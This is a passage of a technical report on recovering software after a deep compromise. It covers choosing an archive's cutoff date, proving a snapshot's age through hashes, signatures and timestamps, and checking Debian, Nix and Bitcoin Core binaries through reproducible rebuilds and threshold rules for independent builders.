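The first row of the table has 20 reachable flaws for each year of age. If a capable attacker has a 5% chance of exploiting each flaw, instead of 0.1%, and the chances are independent, the attacker has a 64% chance of getting into a one-year-old copy. The chance rises to 87% at two years and over 99% at five. Adding the expected harm from backdoors gives a total of about 1.1 at both one year and five years. The newest copy's total is still 0.60.

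Against such an attacker, an unpatched copy that is one year old is hardly safer than one that is five years old. The best choices are to run the newest copy or to patch every reachable flaw in an old one. If the keepers will patch all those flaws anyway, they can choose the date mainly to avoid backdoors and keep the work manageable.

Isolation also has to be nearly complete. One more barrier may deter a person who would need weeks to get past it, but Carlini and colleagues warn that defences which mainly make an attack tedious may be much weaker against someone with an AI model. Disconnecting the network cable and removing the vulnerable program are stronger measures.

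The keepers can repair a known flaw, switch off the affected feature or decide to accept the risk. They can't do any of this for a backdoor that nobody has found, so it may be reasonable to accept an old copy with a long list of known flaws if someone has the time to work through the list.

### How AI could change the best age

If AI systems become good at finding backdoors, the mean latency *m* will fall. If it falls from three years to one, the best age in the first row of the table drops from 6.9 years to 2.3, and in the second row from 2.1 years to about eight months. AI tools also make old flaws public faster, which raises *k* and shortens the best age further.

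The evidence from 2026 is mostly about accidental mistakes, though. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors partly because a standard tool can confirm that such an error is real. No similar tool could have flagged Juniper's altered constants. Choosing a newer copy on the grounds that *m* might have fallen would be premature until someone measures how well AI review finds deliberate backdoors.

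AI systems that insert backdoors would have the opposite effect. When *k* = 0.2, human backdoors alone favour the newest copy. But if AI systems have also inserted 0.6 backdoors a year since February 2025, as in the earlier example, the total harm is 1.41 for a copy made today and 0.69 for one from just before February 2025. Going back further adds more harm from flaws than it removes from backdoors. The best date is the same for any *k* between about 0.11 and 0.44, so under this assumption the keepers would not need to know *k* precisely. If AI systems have inserted almost no backdoors, the newest copy is again best for a machine with *k* = 0.2.

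## Proving that an archive is as old as it claims

A cutoff in February 2025 excludes later attackers only if nobody has altered the copy since then. The keepers therefore need evidence of the capture date that a later attacker could not have produced.

### Dates that anyone can set

Whoever writes a file can give it any date, as an attacker did in 2018 when backdating a script on Webmin's server. Git, the tool most projects use to record changes to their code, stores two dates with each commit, one for when the author wrote the change and one for when someone last recorded it. Both normally come from the clock on the programmer's computer, but Git accepts other values, so someone could write a commit today and date it 2019.

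Programmers can also rewrite a repository's history. Git identifies each commit by a hash of its contents, its dates and other details, and the identifiers of the commits just before it. Changing an old commit therefore changes its identifier and those of all the commits that build on it. Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025) compared successive copies of 111 million public repositories in *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*. In 1.22 million of them, about 1.1%, at least one commit had disappeared between copies. When developers had changed a commit's details but not its files, about three quarters of the commits had a new recording date. Most of these changes are probably harmless, because Git updates that date whenever a programmer amends a commit. But the public repository no longer shows its earlier history, so the researchers had to use copies that someone else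 had saved.

A commit's identifier is more useful than its date for proving an archive's age. Anyone who wrote down the newest identifier in 2020 can use it today to check the whole history up to that commit. The written note is then the evidence for the year, so the archive's keepers have to show how old the note is.

### What a broken hash can still prove

The keepers can prove the age of several terabytes of files by proving the age of one hash that covers them all.

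An attacker might try to find a different file with the same hash as an existing one, which cryptographers call a second preimage. For SHA-1, an old hash function, this should take about 2¹⁶⁰ attempts, which is far beyond any computer. Making a collision, a pair of new files with the same hash, is much easier. The attacker publishes the harmless file and later swaps in the other one. In 2017, researchers at Google and CWI Amsterdam published two such files after about 2⁶³ computations. In 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin estimated that a more flexible version of the attack would cost $45,000.

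Git has used SHA-1 since 2005, according to Help Net Security's *Git 2.51*. Git's developers chose SHA-256 as the successor in 2018, but it will not become the default until version 3.0. *This Week in Source Control* (Nesbitt, 2026) reported on 2 December that the project had published a preview of the third-last release before 3.0. GitHub did not support SHA-256 repositories as of September, according to the software company DeployHQ.

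Chacon (2026), in *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake*, calls the change "ultimately valueless". For proving age, this view has some merit. An attacker has to make both files of a colliding pair before anyone records their hash, so an AI system built in 2026 can't use a collision to alter a file whose SHA-1 hash someone recorded in 2020. The remaining danger is a dishonest contributor who prepared a pair before the cutoff. Git makes this harder by checking for traces of the known collision attacks. The keepers can also compute a SHA-256 hash of each repository's contents without waiting for Git 3.0.

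### One signature for a whole distribution

Debian Wiki's *All about secure apt* explains how Debian protects its packages with a chain of hashes. Packages files list the hash of each package. The Release file lists the hashes of the Packages files, and Debian signs the Release file with the archive's key. According to the Debian Handbook, the signed file has been InRelease since Debian 10. A single signature therefore covers tens of thousands of packages.

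An attacker would have to change both lists and forge the signature to alter one package without breaking the chain. Each maintainer also signs their uploads, but according to Ubuntu's manual, the archive removes that signature after checking it. Users therefore have to trust the archive's key and the people and machines that sign with it.

The signature is evidence of who signed the index, but not of when. The signer's computer supplies the dates in both the index and the signature, so a thief with a key from 2022 could sign a new index in 2026 and date it 2022. An expiry date on the key doesn't prevent this, because the thief can choose any date on which the key was valid. One of Debian's release keys, for example, is valid from February 2021 to February 2029.

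The Debian Wiki proposal *Ditching OpenPGP, a new approach to signing APT repositories* recommends signing each stable release with a one-time key and then destroying it, so that a later intruder can't steal it. This is less practical for continuously updated collections, because Debian has to sign a new index several times a day.

### Timestamps from an authority

An archive's keepers can have an outside party vouch for its date using RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001. They send a hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the current time, signs the result and returns it without ever seeing the files. If they send the hash of Debian's InRelease file, one timestamp covers every package in that index.

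The timestamping authority must set its clock honestly and protect its key. An attacker who steals the key or finds a weakness in the mathematics behind the signature can backdate any file.

Such a weakness is now a practical concern. On 3 December, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser would stop trusting website certificate authorities that use ECDSA P-256, a widely used type of signature key. Websites had 102 days to replace their certificates. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect the US government's new "post-quantum" standards. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) does not name the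 affected algorithms. If they include a signature algorithm that timestamping authorities use, attackers may eventually be able to forge a timestamp dated 2020.

The archive's keepers can protect an old timestamp by getting a new one, made with a stronger algorithm, that covers both the files and the old timestamp. They need to do this while the old algorithm is still sound, which is hard to time because an attacker may find a weakness years before anyone announces it. Given the December news, renewing now seems wise.

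Hashes will probably last longer than today's signatures. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) assessed two attacks that an Anthropic model had found. One reduced the estimated strength of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, from 128 bits to at most 108. The other broke seven of the ten rounds of AES, a standard cipher, and posed no threat to the full version. AES is not a hash function, but cryptographers class both as symmetric cryptography, so the AES result is mildly encouraging for hashes.

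### Public logs, Bitcoin and newspapers

A public append-only log, such as Go's database of module hashes, makes it harder for one dishonest party to alter old entries. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the root, depends on every entry. In a log of a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to show that an entry is included. If the operator later inserts something among the entries from 2022, the root for 2022 changes, and anyone who saved the old root can detect it.

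An attacker who controls the log can still give a new entry a false time, or show one version of the log to the keepers and another to everyone else. Several outsiders have to save the roots and compare them to catch this, because otherwise the log is no better evidence than the operator's word.

OpenTimestamps, a free service that the programmer Peter Todd created in 2016, stores hashes in Bitcoin's blockchain, the public record of all Bitcoin transactions. In his announcement, Todd explains that the service can combine an unlimited number of timestamps into one transaction. He later timestamped 750 million files from the Internet Archive this way, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*. To backdate a hash, an attacker would have to redo the computation for the old block and every block since, and overtake the rest of the network. This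 protection relies on hashing, so a broken signature algorithm would not by itself change the dates. The time in a block can be off by an hour or two, which hardly matters for a cutoff.

Anyone checking an OpenTimestamps proof needs a genuine copy of the blockchain and trustworthy software to read it, so the description "trustless" in slides from SFSCON (2025), a free software conference, is a little too strong. The service returns a proof within about a second, but *OpenTimestamps Viewer* explains that this proof at first only names a timestamping server. The archive's keepers must come back after the server has published its Bitcoin transaction and save the completed proof. If they seal the unfinished proof and the server later shuts down, they may have no proof at all.

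A hash printed in a newspaper can also show that an archive existed by a certain date. Starting in 1995, the company Surety printed a hash every week in the classified advertisements of *The New York Times*. To forge an old hash, an attacker would have to replace copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world. This method has no secret key that an attacker could steal, but the hash function must remain secure.

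All these methods prove that data existed by a certain time, but not that anyone had published it. An attacker could have timestamped a malicious version of a program in 2022, kept it private, and put it into an archive in 2026 with a genuine proof of age. It is therefore better to timestamp a distribution's published index than a single file of unknown origin.

### The archives that exist

The site snapshot.debian.org stores past states of the Debian archive from 2005 onwards. It has source and binary packages with their signed indexes, and it captures the main archive about every six hours. It is the most useful public collection for a recovery team, but it has gaps. In September 2019, a package with an extremely long filename stopped the imports, and the snapshots from the 4th to the 8th are lost.

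The date in a snapshot's web address can be earlier than the date the site received the files. Debian's *Older News* mentions that historical snapshots of one collection were imported later. The site also still identifies files by SHA-1, though a move to SHA-256 is planned. The use of SHA-1 is less of a concern because keepers can check packages against the SHA-256 hashes in the signed indexes.

Software Heritage has source code from more than 370 million projects and keeps the earlier state of a repository when a developer rewrites it. However, Rapaport and colleagues had to exclude 199 million of the roughly 310 million projects in their dataset because the archive had visited them fewer than twice. Those projects have no later capture to compare with the first. The archive also misses any change that someone makes and removes between two visits.

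Both archives record their own capture dates, so an intruder with enough access could alter the files and the dates together. The keepers can guard against this by copying the files they need onto write-once discs and giving the discs to organisations that share no staff, network or passwords. Someone could still burn a new disc and put the old label on it, so the holders need to record each disc's hash when they receive it and keep track of who has had access. Trusting the film in GitHub's Arctic Code Vault also depends on knowing who has had access to it.

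### Copies that were never connected

If two organisations copied a file in 2022 and their copies still match, neither copy has changed since then, unless someone changed both in the same way. If the copies differ, at least one has changed, and a third copy or a timestamp can help show which. Anyone who had saved a copy of the Cemu files in April 2026 could have compared it with the backdoored version on the release page in May and seen the difference.

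If two copies of an archive match, that is evidence only that neither has changed since they were taken from the same source. If an attacker altered the file on the original server in 2021, two copies made in 2022 would both contain the alteration and still match. Comparing copies of the imitation BoltDB module would have failed for this reason.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a one in ten chance of altering any one copy unnoticed. If three organisations hold separate copies, the chance of altering all three is one in 1,000, as long as the attempts are independent. But if all three downloaded their copies from one server last week, the attacker only had to alter the copy on that server beforehand, and the chance is still one in ten.

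By this standard, snapshot.debian.org counts as one copy because a single server does all the importing, even though two sites serve it to the public. During an outage in the project's early years, another machine kept taking its own snapshots, which the administrators later merged into the main database. If they had kept the two sets apart, they could now compare them. Tails, a privacy-focused operating system based on Debian, also takes dated snapshots of Debian's archive. These would be useful for comparison, but Tails deletes them when it no longer needs them, according to its *Time-based snapshots of upstream APT repositories*.

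### A worked example

Suppose the keepers want to use Debian's xz package 5.2.5-2.1, which includes Collin's patch for xzgrep, and need to show that it existed unchanged on 1 June 2022. They can start with metasnap.debian.net, which lists the snapshot dates on which Debian had a given version of a package (described in Schauer Marin Rodrigues and Pierret, 2021, *Making use of snapshot.debian.org for fun and profit*). If 1 June is listed, the keepers download the package and that day's indexes from snapshot.debian.org. They also need to note the snapshot's exact time, because the site substitutes the latest earlier snapshot if it has none for the time they request.

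| Check | What it shows if it succeeds | What the keepers still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the package's SHA-256 hash with the entry in Packages | The package is the one in this index | SHA-256 is sound |
| Compare the hash of Packages with the entry in InRelease | The signed index covers the package | SHA-256 is sound |
| Check the signature on InRelease, using a key from a Debian disc made in 2021 | Someone with Debian's key signed the index | The disc is genuine, and nobody stole the key or broke the signature algorithm |
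| Compare InRelease with a copy that another organisation has held offline since June 2022 | Nobody has changed the index since the copies separated | The holder's records are honest, and nobody replaced the offline copy |
| Check an OpenTimestamps proof for InRelease from that day | The index existed by about that time | The copy of the blockchain is genuine |

Debian's installation program normally rejects an index this old as expired, so the keepers have to turn off the expiry check but leave the signature check on.

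The first three checks need only public files and an old disc. Only the fourth and fifth protect against a stolen key, and they require that somebody saved a copy or made a timestamp in 2022. A timestamp made today proves only that the index existed today. If the keepers use only the first three checks, they rely on Debian's server for the date and on Debian's key for everything else. That may be acceptable if they fear a criminal who broke into a mirror, but not if they fear a state that may have taken the key.

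Even if all five checks succeed, the keepers are still assuming that the computer that ran them is clean, which is risky after a deep compromise. They could repeat the calculations on several old machines from different makers, with software from different sources. An attacker would then have to make every machine give the same wrong answer. The checks also can't show whether the package was free of backdoors on 1 June 2022, or whether Debian built it from the source code stored beside it.

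## Rebuilding archived binaries from their source

Debian's signed index can show which xz binary the project published in June 2022, but not whether that binary came from the source stored beside it. The keepers can check this by rebuilding the package. If the build is reproducible, a clean rebuild produces a bit-for-bit identical file. If an intruder had added code to the binary on Debian's build machine, the rebuilt file would lack it and the two hashes would differ.

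A tampered binary matches a rebuild from its source only if the same tampering also affects the rebuild. That can happen when the malicious code is in the source, or when both builds use the same backdoored compiler.

### One package, step by step

To rebuild Debian's xz 5.2.5-2.1, the keepers start with its archived source. Debian stores the source as the project's release tarball, a file with Debian's patches and build instructions, and a short signed list of hashes.

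They also need the .buildinfo file, which Debian's build machine wrote when it first built the package. According to LWN, a Linux news site, this file lists the name and version of every package required for the build, the build directory and the hashes of the finished packages. The version numbers matter because a different compiler version often produces different machine code from the same source.

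A Debian tool called debrebuild automates most of the remaining steps. It calls programs, described in *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), that fetch the listed package versions from the snapshot archive, install them in an empty system and run the build there, isolated from the rest of the machine. Building xz requires xz itself, so the keepers have to accept an older binary of the program they are checking.

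Finally, they compare the new package's hash with the recorded one. If the hashes differ, a program called diffoscope can help them find out why. It unpacks both packages and any archives inside them, turns binary formats into readable text where it can, and lists the differences. These may be a single date or several pages of machine instructions.

### Harmless differences and their remedies

Most mismatches have dull causes. heise's *Debian 14* mentions timestamps, random build IDs and files packed in an unpredictable order.

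| Cause | What differs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Build date | A date in a manual page or version message | Use the date of the last source change, which the build passes to its tools in a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH |
| Build directory | The directory's name, copied into the binary | Build in the directory that the .buildinfo file names |
| File order | The order of files inside an archive | Sort the names before packing |
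| Random build ID | A label that is new each time | Compute the label from the contents, or leave it out |
| Machine details | The kernel version or number of processor cores | Stop the build from copying them |
| The compiler itself | The arrangement of the machine code | Repair the compiler, as Haskell's developers did with an optional setting |

These remedies are easy to apply to software still under development but harder to apply to archived software. An archive's keepers can control the build directory and sometimes the clock, but if an old program copies the time into its binary, they would have to change its source to prevent that. The change would itself make the rebuilt binary differ from the original.

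Explaining the remaining mismatches is slow work. *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) searched the differences in 165,976 packages for four common causes: dates, machine details, copied settings and build IDs. Dates appeared in 13%, but the four together explained only 19.2%. An attacker's change could go unexamined among the other four-fifths for a long time. So a mismatch is mostly a reason to look further, even though a match is strong evidence that the binary came from its source.

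### Debian's rule and its current rates

On 9 May 2026, Debian started to keep packages out of forky, its next release, if it cannot reproduce them. According to Debian's *bits from the release team*, the block applies to new packages and to existing ones that used to be reproducible. Packages already in forky that have never been reproducible can stay for now. Gevers (2026) pointed out in *Re: bits from the release team* that maintainers can also ask for an exception. Forky will therefore probably still contain some binaries that nobody has matched to their source.

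The rule relies on results from reproduce.debian.net, a service that rebuilds the packages Debian distributes. Levsen gave these rates on the day the block began:

| Debian collection | Packages for all processor types | Packages for amd64 |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| Forky, the next release | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Trixie, the current stable release | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| Security updates for trixie | 82.9% | 82.7% |

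In the last row, about one security update in six had no matching rebuild, which is awkward for anyone who plans to combine an old snapshot with recent fixes. That share comes from small numbers, though, with only 15 failing source packages for amd64.

Users can check their own machines with debian-repro-status. In Levsen's example, 60 of 2,268 installed packages were not reproducible. A small recovery system can be more reproducible. In June, the Reproducible Builds project (2026) reported that a minimal Debian unstable image was 100% reproducible and that Debian's installer was reproducible for the first time.

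An older test, which began in 2014, builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions and compares the results. Gevers calls it a "stress test". It is good for finding fragile builds, but it doesn't check the file that users download, so it can't reveal an intruder on Debian's build machines. For this reason, Reproducible Builds (2026), in its May report, called the change to rebuilding the distributed files essential.

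Levsen reported in *Rebuilding what is distributed from ftp.debian.org* (2024) that 96% of packages passed the older test in November 2024, but the new service could reproduce only 33% of the distributed ones. Much of the gap came from poor records. The snapshot archive lacked many of the tool versions named in the .buildinfo files, which probably affected 20% of packages. The files had also long omitted fakeroot, a tool used in many builds, and Levsen guessed that this accounted for a similar share.

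Compilers are among the harder packages to reproduce. The same talk listed 96 unreproducible packages among the roughly 5,500 involved in building Debian's basic development tools, including the compilers for Rust and Haskell. According to the May report, the older test built gcc, the main C compiler, without some of its usual optimisations. Vagrant Cascadian, a Reproducible Builds developer, switched them back on because leaving them out gave a false sense of reproducibility.

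Rebuilds match the published files much less often outside the Linux distributions. Reproducible Builds (2026) described a study of 12,180 popular releases from the Python Package Index, in which two automated rebuilding tools produced matching files 15.4% and 19.1% of the time. Ignoring differences that don't affect the program could raise those shares considerably, but the keepers would then have to trust the software used to choose which differences to ignore.

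### Rebuilding software several years later

Nix and Guix are package managers designed to restore exact build environments. Each package's recipe fixes its inputs, including the compiler and the hash of the source, and the build can't use anything else. Old software should therefore be easiest to rebuild with these tools.

Malka and colleagues took 29 snapshots of the Nix collection from 2015 to 2024 and rebuilt about 1.32 million packages. In all but one snapshot, over 99% of the packages still built. In the exception, from July 2015, a third of the packages failed, nearly all because the same old tool crashed. The tool had worked in 2015, and a later change to the isolated environment in which Nix runs its builds probably made it crash.

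The share of rebuilt packages that were identical to the originals rose from 35% in 2015 to 93% in 2024. A single faulty update can temporarily reverse such gains. In June 2020, a new version of Python's package installer cut the share of reproducible Python packages from 96% to 6%. The share was back at 96% in the next snapshot, four months later.

The researchers reached the figure of over 99% by downloading ready-made binaries of everything each package depended on, which is unsafe after a deep compromise. They calculated that if those dependencies had to be built too, more than 90% of packages would still succeed in 11 of the snapshots. In the other 18, an average of 35.6% would fail because something they depended on had failed. One failed build of dejagnu, a testing tool, would have blocked 51,405 other packages. That build succeeded on another attempt, and retrying would have prevented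 more than half of the knock-on failures.

Guix's developers tried to rebuild packages from May 2019 from source. *Adventures on the quest for long-term reproducible deployment* calls their most frequent problem "time traps", builds that stop working after a certain date. The tests for the encryption library OpenSSL used certificates that had since expired. OpenJDK, which runs Java programs, failed to build because its currency data was more than ten years old.

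The developers avoided the traps by building in a virtual machine with its clock set to January 2020 and a simulated processor from that period. One later version of OpenSSL needed a different date because some of its test certificates were not valid before April 2020. The source had also become harder to find. The Software Heritage archive held 94% of the source for Guix's packages from January 2024, but only 72% for those from May 2019.

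A package that can be rebuilt today may not be rebuildable in five years. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (Nanni, Malka and colleagues, 2026) tested 18,904 versions of Android apps that the F-Droid app store had once reproduced. Of these, 83.7% still built, and 94% of those builds were identical to the originals, so about 79% of all the versions could still be reproduced. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the build failures. The keepers can avoid much of this loss by rebuilding packages when they seal the archive and storing the tools, dependencies and results with the packages.

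### The check after the xz backdoor

When the xz backdoor became public in March 2024, Debian and Ubuntu developers worried that the backdoored library might have altered other packages on their build machines. Philipp Kern asked whether someone could test Debian's recent security updates by rebuilding them, and Cascadian did so within a day.

Cascadian (2024), in *Reproducible Builds for recent Debian security updates*, reported that every completed rebuild matched Debian's published file. Cascadian rebuilt 11 security updates for bookworm, the stable release at the time, including the file server Samba and the web proxy Squid. Cascadian also rebuilt the emergency replacement for xz in Debian's unstable collection. A twelfth update, openvswitch, had not finished building. Cascadian had not tried Chromium, Firefox or Thunderbird, which take a lot of time and disk space to build, or any updates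 for the older release, bullseye.

Eleven matches make widespread tampering unlikely, but a sample that small could easily miss a few altered packages. If an attacker had altered one update in 20, there would still be a 57% chance that 11 updates chosen at random all matched.

Cascadian's own machine may also have run the bad xz at some point, because it had built software with packages from the unstable collection in the preceding months. The rebuild of xz may even have used a vulnerable version as one of its tools. If the payload had altered both builds in the same way, the hashes would still have matched. This possibility weakens the evidence, but it is unlikely to explain the match, since nobody has found any sign that the payload altered builds.

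The bookworm packages were much easier to rebuild than xz. Cascadian needed some trial and error to find the right snapshot for xz, because the unstable collection changes constantly, while a stable release hardly changes. This is a practical reason to base an archive on a stable release.

### Which attacks a rebuild would expose

A rebuild can expose code that an attacker added after the point where the keepers start the rebuild. The table shows how this applies to attacks described earlier, assuming the software was reproducible and the second build machine was clean.

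| Attack | Where the malicious code entered | Would the rebuild differ? |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds' Orion | A tool replaced a source file during the build | Yes |
| Cemu 2.6 for Linux | An attacker replaced the finished files on the release page | Yes |
| Webmin | An attacker altered a script on the build server | Yes, if the rebuild starts from the Git repository |
| xz 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 | The attacker put the triggering script in the release tarball | No |
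| Juniper's altered constant | Apparently in the source code | No |
| Imitation BoltDB module for Go | In the source that Go's download service supplied | No |

SolarWinds could have detected the backdoor in Orion by compiling the software again on a separate machine and comparing the two binaries. The source repository was clean, so the second binary would have lacked the backdoor. Rebuilding on the infected server would have been useless, because the attackers' tool inserted the backdoor whenever Orion was built there. Customers couldn't have made this comparison because they didn't have the source.

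With xz, a faithful rebuild would have reproduced the backdoor. Debian's source package contained both the malicious tarball and the file of Debian build instructions that the hidden script looked for. The script would have unpacked the payload again, and the hashes would have matched because the binary did come from the published source. Catching the attack required comparing the tarball with the public repository or reading the build scripts.

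### What an earlier cutoff loses

Reproduce.debian.net covers trixie, released in August 2025, and later collections, but not bookworm, released in June 2023, or anything earlier. If the keepers move their cutoff back from trixie to bookworm, attackers will have had two fewer years to insert backdoors, but the keepers will lose a public record of which binaries match their source.

The earlier formula for latent backdoors, with the same inputs for human attackers, gives a rough comparison between rebuilding a newer release and using an older one. It assumes here that half of the backdoors enter during the build, an invented share, and that a matching rebuild rules them out. In December 2026, trixie would then hold an average of 0.20 latent backdoors, allowing for the 4.4% of its amd64 packages without a match. Bookworm, the older release, would hold 0.19 without any rebuilding, so its extra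 age would give it almost no advantage over a rebuilt trixie. Backdoors inserted by AI systems since February 2025 would add only to trixie's total and could make bookworm the better choice.

If the keepers rebuilt bookworm themselves and matched 95% of it, its figure would fall to about 0.10. Cascadian's 11 matches suggest that many bookworm packages would pass. In the older test, 96.9% of packages were reproducible in bookworm, 96.2% in bullseye, 93.9% in buster and 93.2% in stretch (2017). Those rates are encouraging, but the experience of November 2024 gives reason not to expect the same from the distributed files.

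A package's chances of being rebuilt exactly depend on whether its build tools were saved, as well as on its age. According to Levsen, the snapshot archive failed to save many states of Debian for roughly two years before July 2024. A package built in 2023 may be harder to match than one built in 2021 if the exact tools were never saved. The keepers can check this by trying to rebuild a sample of packages before they choose a cutoff date.

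Packages often became reproducible without anyone intending it. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, examined 100 changes that had made a Nix package reproducible. The developers did not mention reproducibility in 93 of them, and 76 were routine updates to a newer version. An archive whose cutoff predates those updates excludes them, and often nobody has written a separate fix that its keepers could apply to the old version.

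### Replacing old binaries with new builds

The keepers could also discard the old binaries and recompile everything from the old source. The source would keep its early cutoff date, and the new binaries would contain nothing an attacker had added during the original builds. This would work even for packages that were never reproducible, because the new binaries would not have to match the originals. Progress Linux did much the same after the xz backdoor, rebuilding its packages on new hardware.

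Rebuilding from source is a good defense against an attack like the one on SolarWinds, but it works only if the builds succeed. The Nix and Guix results show that one expired certificate or missing library can stop thousands of packages from building. Malka and colleagues suggest skipping a package's tests when only the tests fail. That is reasonable when the cause is an expired certificate, but less so when the program gives a wrong result on newer hardware.

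A new binary also hasn't been tested by years of use. Millions of people may have used the original, so someone has probably noticed if it crashes or corrupts files. That evidence carries over to a new build if it matches the original bit for bit, but not if it was made with a newer compiler, which may also reject the old code or expose a mistake that used to be harmless. Using the compiler from the archive avoids most of these problems, but that compiler may itself contain a backdoor.

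Rebuilding takes a manageable amount of computing. The Nix experiment took 21,480 hours of build time. Its snapshots averaged about 740 hours and more than 46,000 packages each, far more packages than a recovery team needs. Finding missing source and working out why a build has stopped would probably take longer than the compiling.

The most sensible first step is to rebuild each old binary from its source and compare the hashes. If they match, the keepers can use the original, which has both an early date and a record of use. If the two binaries differ only in a date or a directory name, the original is probably still acceptable. For the rest, a new build from the old source is safer than a binary with unexplained differences, provided that the keepers test the new build before an emergency. They can't do any of this for closed software whose source they don't have, so its archived binaries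 remain only as trustworthy as the company that built them.

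## How many independent builders, and what they share

An attacker who controls both the machine that first built a package and the machine that rebuilds it can make them produce the same backdoored file, so the hashes will match. This is harder under a threshold rule, where the keepers accept a binary only if at least *k* of *n* builders report the same hash. The attacker then has to control *k* builders and make them all produce the same false result.

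### The arithmetic of agreement

If an attacker has a 0.05 chance of controlling any one builder, and these chances are independent, the chance of controlling three builders is 0.05³ = 0.000125, or one in 8,000.

Now suppose that the builders also have something in common, such as a compiler, and that there is a 0.01 chance that an attacker controls all of them through it. The total chance becomes

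0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0101

The shared cause accounts for almost 99% of this total. The next table applies the same invented figures to other rules. Its last column covers a different problem, where the rule rejects an honest binary because too few builders reproduce it. That column assumes each builder fails one time in ten for ordinary reasons, such as a missing tool.

| Rule | Chance of a false match, independent causes only | Chance with a shared cause of 0.01 | Honest binaries accepted |
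|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.05 | 0.0595 | 90% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.00725 | 0.0172 | 97.2% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.000125 | 0.0101 | 72.9% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.000003 | 0.0100 | 99.8% |

Increasing the number of builders from three to ten makes honest binaries easier to accept, but it hardly lowers the risk once there is a shared cause. Making the builders more different helps much more. If that reduced the chance of a shared cause from 0.01 to 0.001, the total risk for three out of three would fall to 0.0011, a ninefold improvement.

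The figures for independent builders are probably too high, because two unconnected attackers would insert different code and the resulting hashes would not match. The last column is probably too optimistic, since a build date copied into a binary would make all ten builders fail at once.

Independence is also easy to assume where it doesn't exist. In the dissertation *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), the computer scientist David A. Wheeler discusses an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had several programmers separately write a program to the same specification. When one program failed on an input, the others were more likely than chance to fail on it too, perhaps because the programmers all found the same parts of the specification hard.

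### Bitcoin Core's signed builds

Bitcoin Core, a program for taking part in the Bitcoin network, has an unusually developed system of this kind. When its developers mark a new version as ready, volunteers compile it on their own machines, using Guix to get identical tools. Each volunteer signs a list of the compiled files' hashes and submits it to a public repository. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *The Core Issue*, anyone can take part, and many regular signers don't write code for the project.

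The Windows and macOS versions also need a code signature, which only a few people can make. According to Bitcoin Core, builders therefore compare hashes twice, once for the files they compiled and again after attaching the code signatures. The second set of hashes covers the files on the project's website.

Bitcoin Core's release instructions used to call for three or more matching builds before someone combined the signed lists. A developer, glozow, in *[doc] update release-process.md and backports section of CONTRIBUTING*, raised the number to six. Users can also set their own threshold with the script described in the project's *Verify Binaries*, which checks the signatures on a release and then compares the downloaded files with the signed hashes. One example there requires ten trusted signatures.

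An archive's keepers would do better to count only builders they have chosen, because inventing ten builders is much easier than compromising ten real ones. The campaign against xz probably used several fake identities, and a patient attacker could run several honest-looking builders for years. In March 2026 dplusplus1024 (2026), in *verifybinaries*, pointed out that the script's threshold also counted valid signatures from keys the user had not chosen to trust. The contributor proposed a fix but withdrew it within hours after concluding that the behaviour was probably intentional. Michael Ford, a Bitcoin Core developer, replied that this was at least the second such confusion in two months.

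Counting the builders also overstates their independence. Kaburu's *Bitcoin Core Guix Attestation Guide*, based on building version 31.0 in April 2026, explains how to become one. Building the Linux and Windows versions takes four to eight hours on an eight-core machine. The guide recommends Ford's recipe for a container with Guix already installed, so newcomers who follow it all depend on that recipe. It also requires an x86-64 machine, which usually means a processor from Intel or AMD.

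According to Bitcoin Core's older build instructions, Guix downloads ready-made binaries from its own build farm instead of building them, unless the builder sets --no-substitutes. Guix calls this "substitution", and Kaburu's list of common errors includes a timeout during it. An intruder at the build farm could therefore reach many of the builders at once. Most volunteers have good reason to accept the downloads, since building every tool takes far longer. But for a recovery archive, one builder who has set that option may be more valuable than several who haven't.

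### Rebuilders for Debian and Arch

Bitcoin Core is a single program, but a Linux distribution can have tens of thousands of packages, too many for volunteers to rebuild by hand. A program called rebuilderd watches for new packages and tries to reproduce each one from its source. reproduce.debian.net runs it for Debian (Reproducible Builds 2026, February report), and other people run it for Arch Linux.

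These results protect users only if something checks them before installation. *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released* (kpcyrd, 26 November 2025) announced a tool that does this for apt, Debian's package installer. The user chooses *n* rebuilders and a threshold *k*. When apt downloads a package, the tool fetches the rebuilders' signed statements and blocks the package unless at least *k* rebuilders have reproduced it. Debian has since packaged version 0.1.2 (Debian, *rust-repro-threshold*).

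This rule is stricter than requiring builders to agree with each other, because the rebuilders' output must match the file that Debian published. An attacker has to control Debian's build as well as *k* rebuilders.

The repro-threshold tool is "very experimental", according to its documentation. It can't yet check packages for Arch, although an older tool by kpcyrd has offered a similar check there since 2022. Repro-threshold also has a "blindly trust" list for packages that nobody can reproduce yet. When kpcyrd announced the tool, the Linux kernel was one such package on Arch. The kernel controls everything else on a machine, so an exception for it would be very attractive to an attacker. Keepers who use such a list could limit its length, record a reason for each entry, and check those packages in some other way.

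NixOS, a distribution based on Nix, has a server that collects hashes from independent builders. Julien Malka and Arnout Engelen launched it in November 2025, according to Reproducible Builds (2025). Each builder signs its own results, so archivists could save each signed result and decide later which ones to count.

### What the builders have in common

| What builders share | How it could affect all of them | How to vary it |
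|---|---|---|
| Compiler binary | It adds the same backdoor to every build | Check it with an unrelated compiler, or build a new one from very small beginnings |
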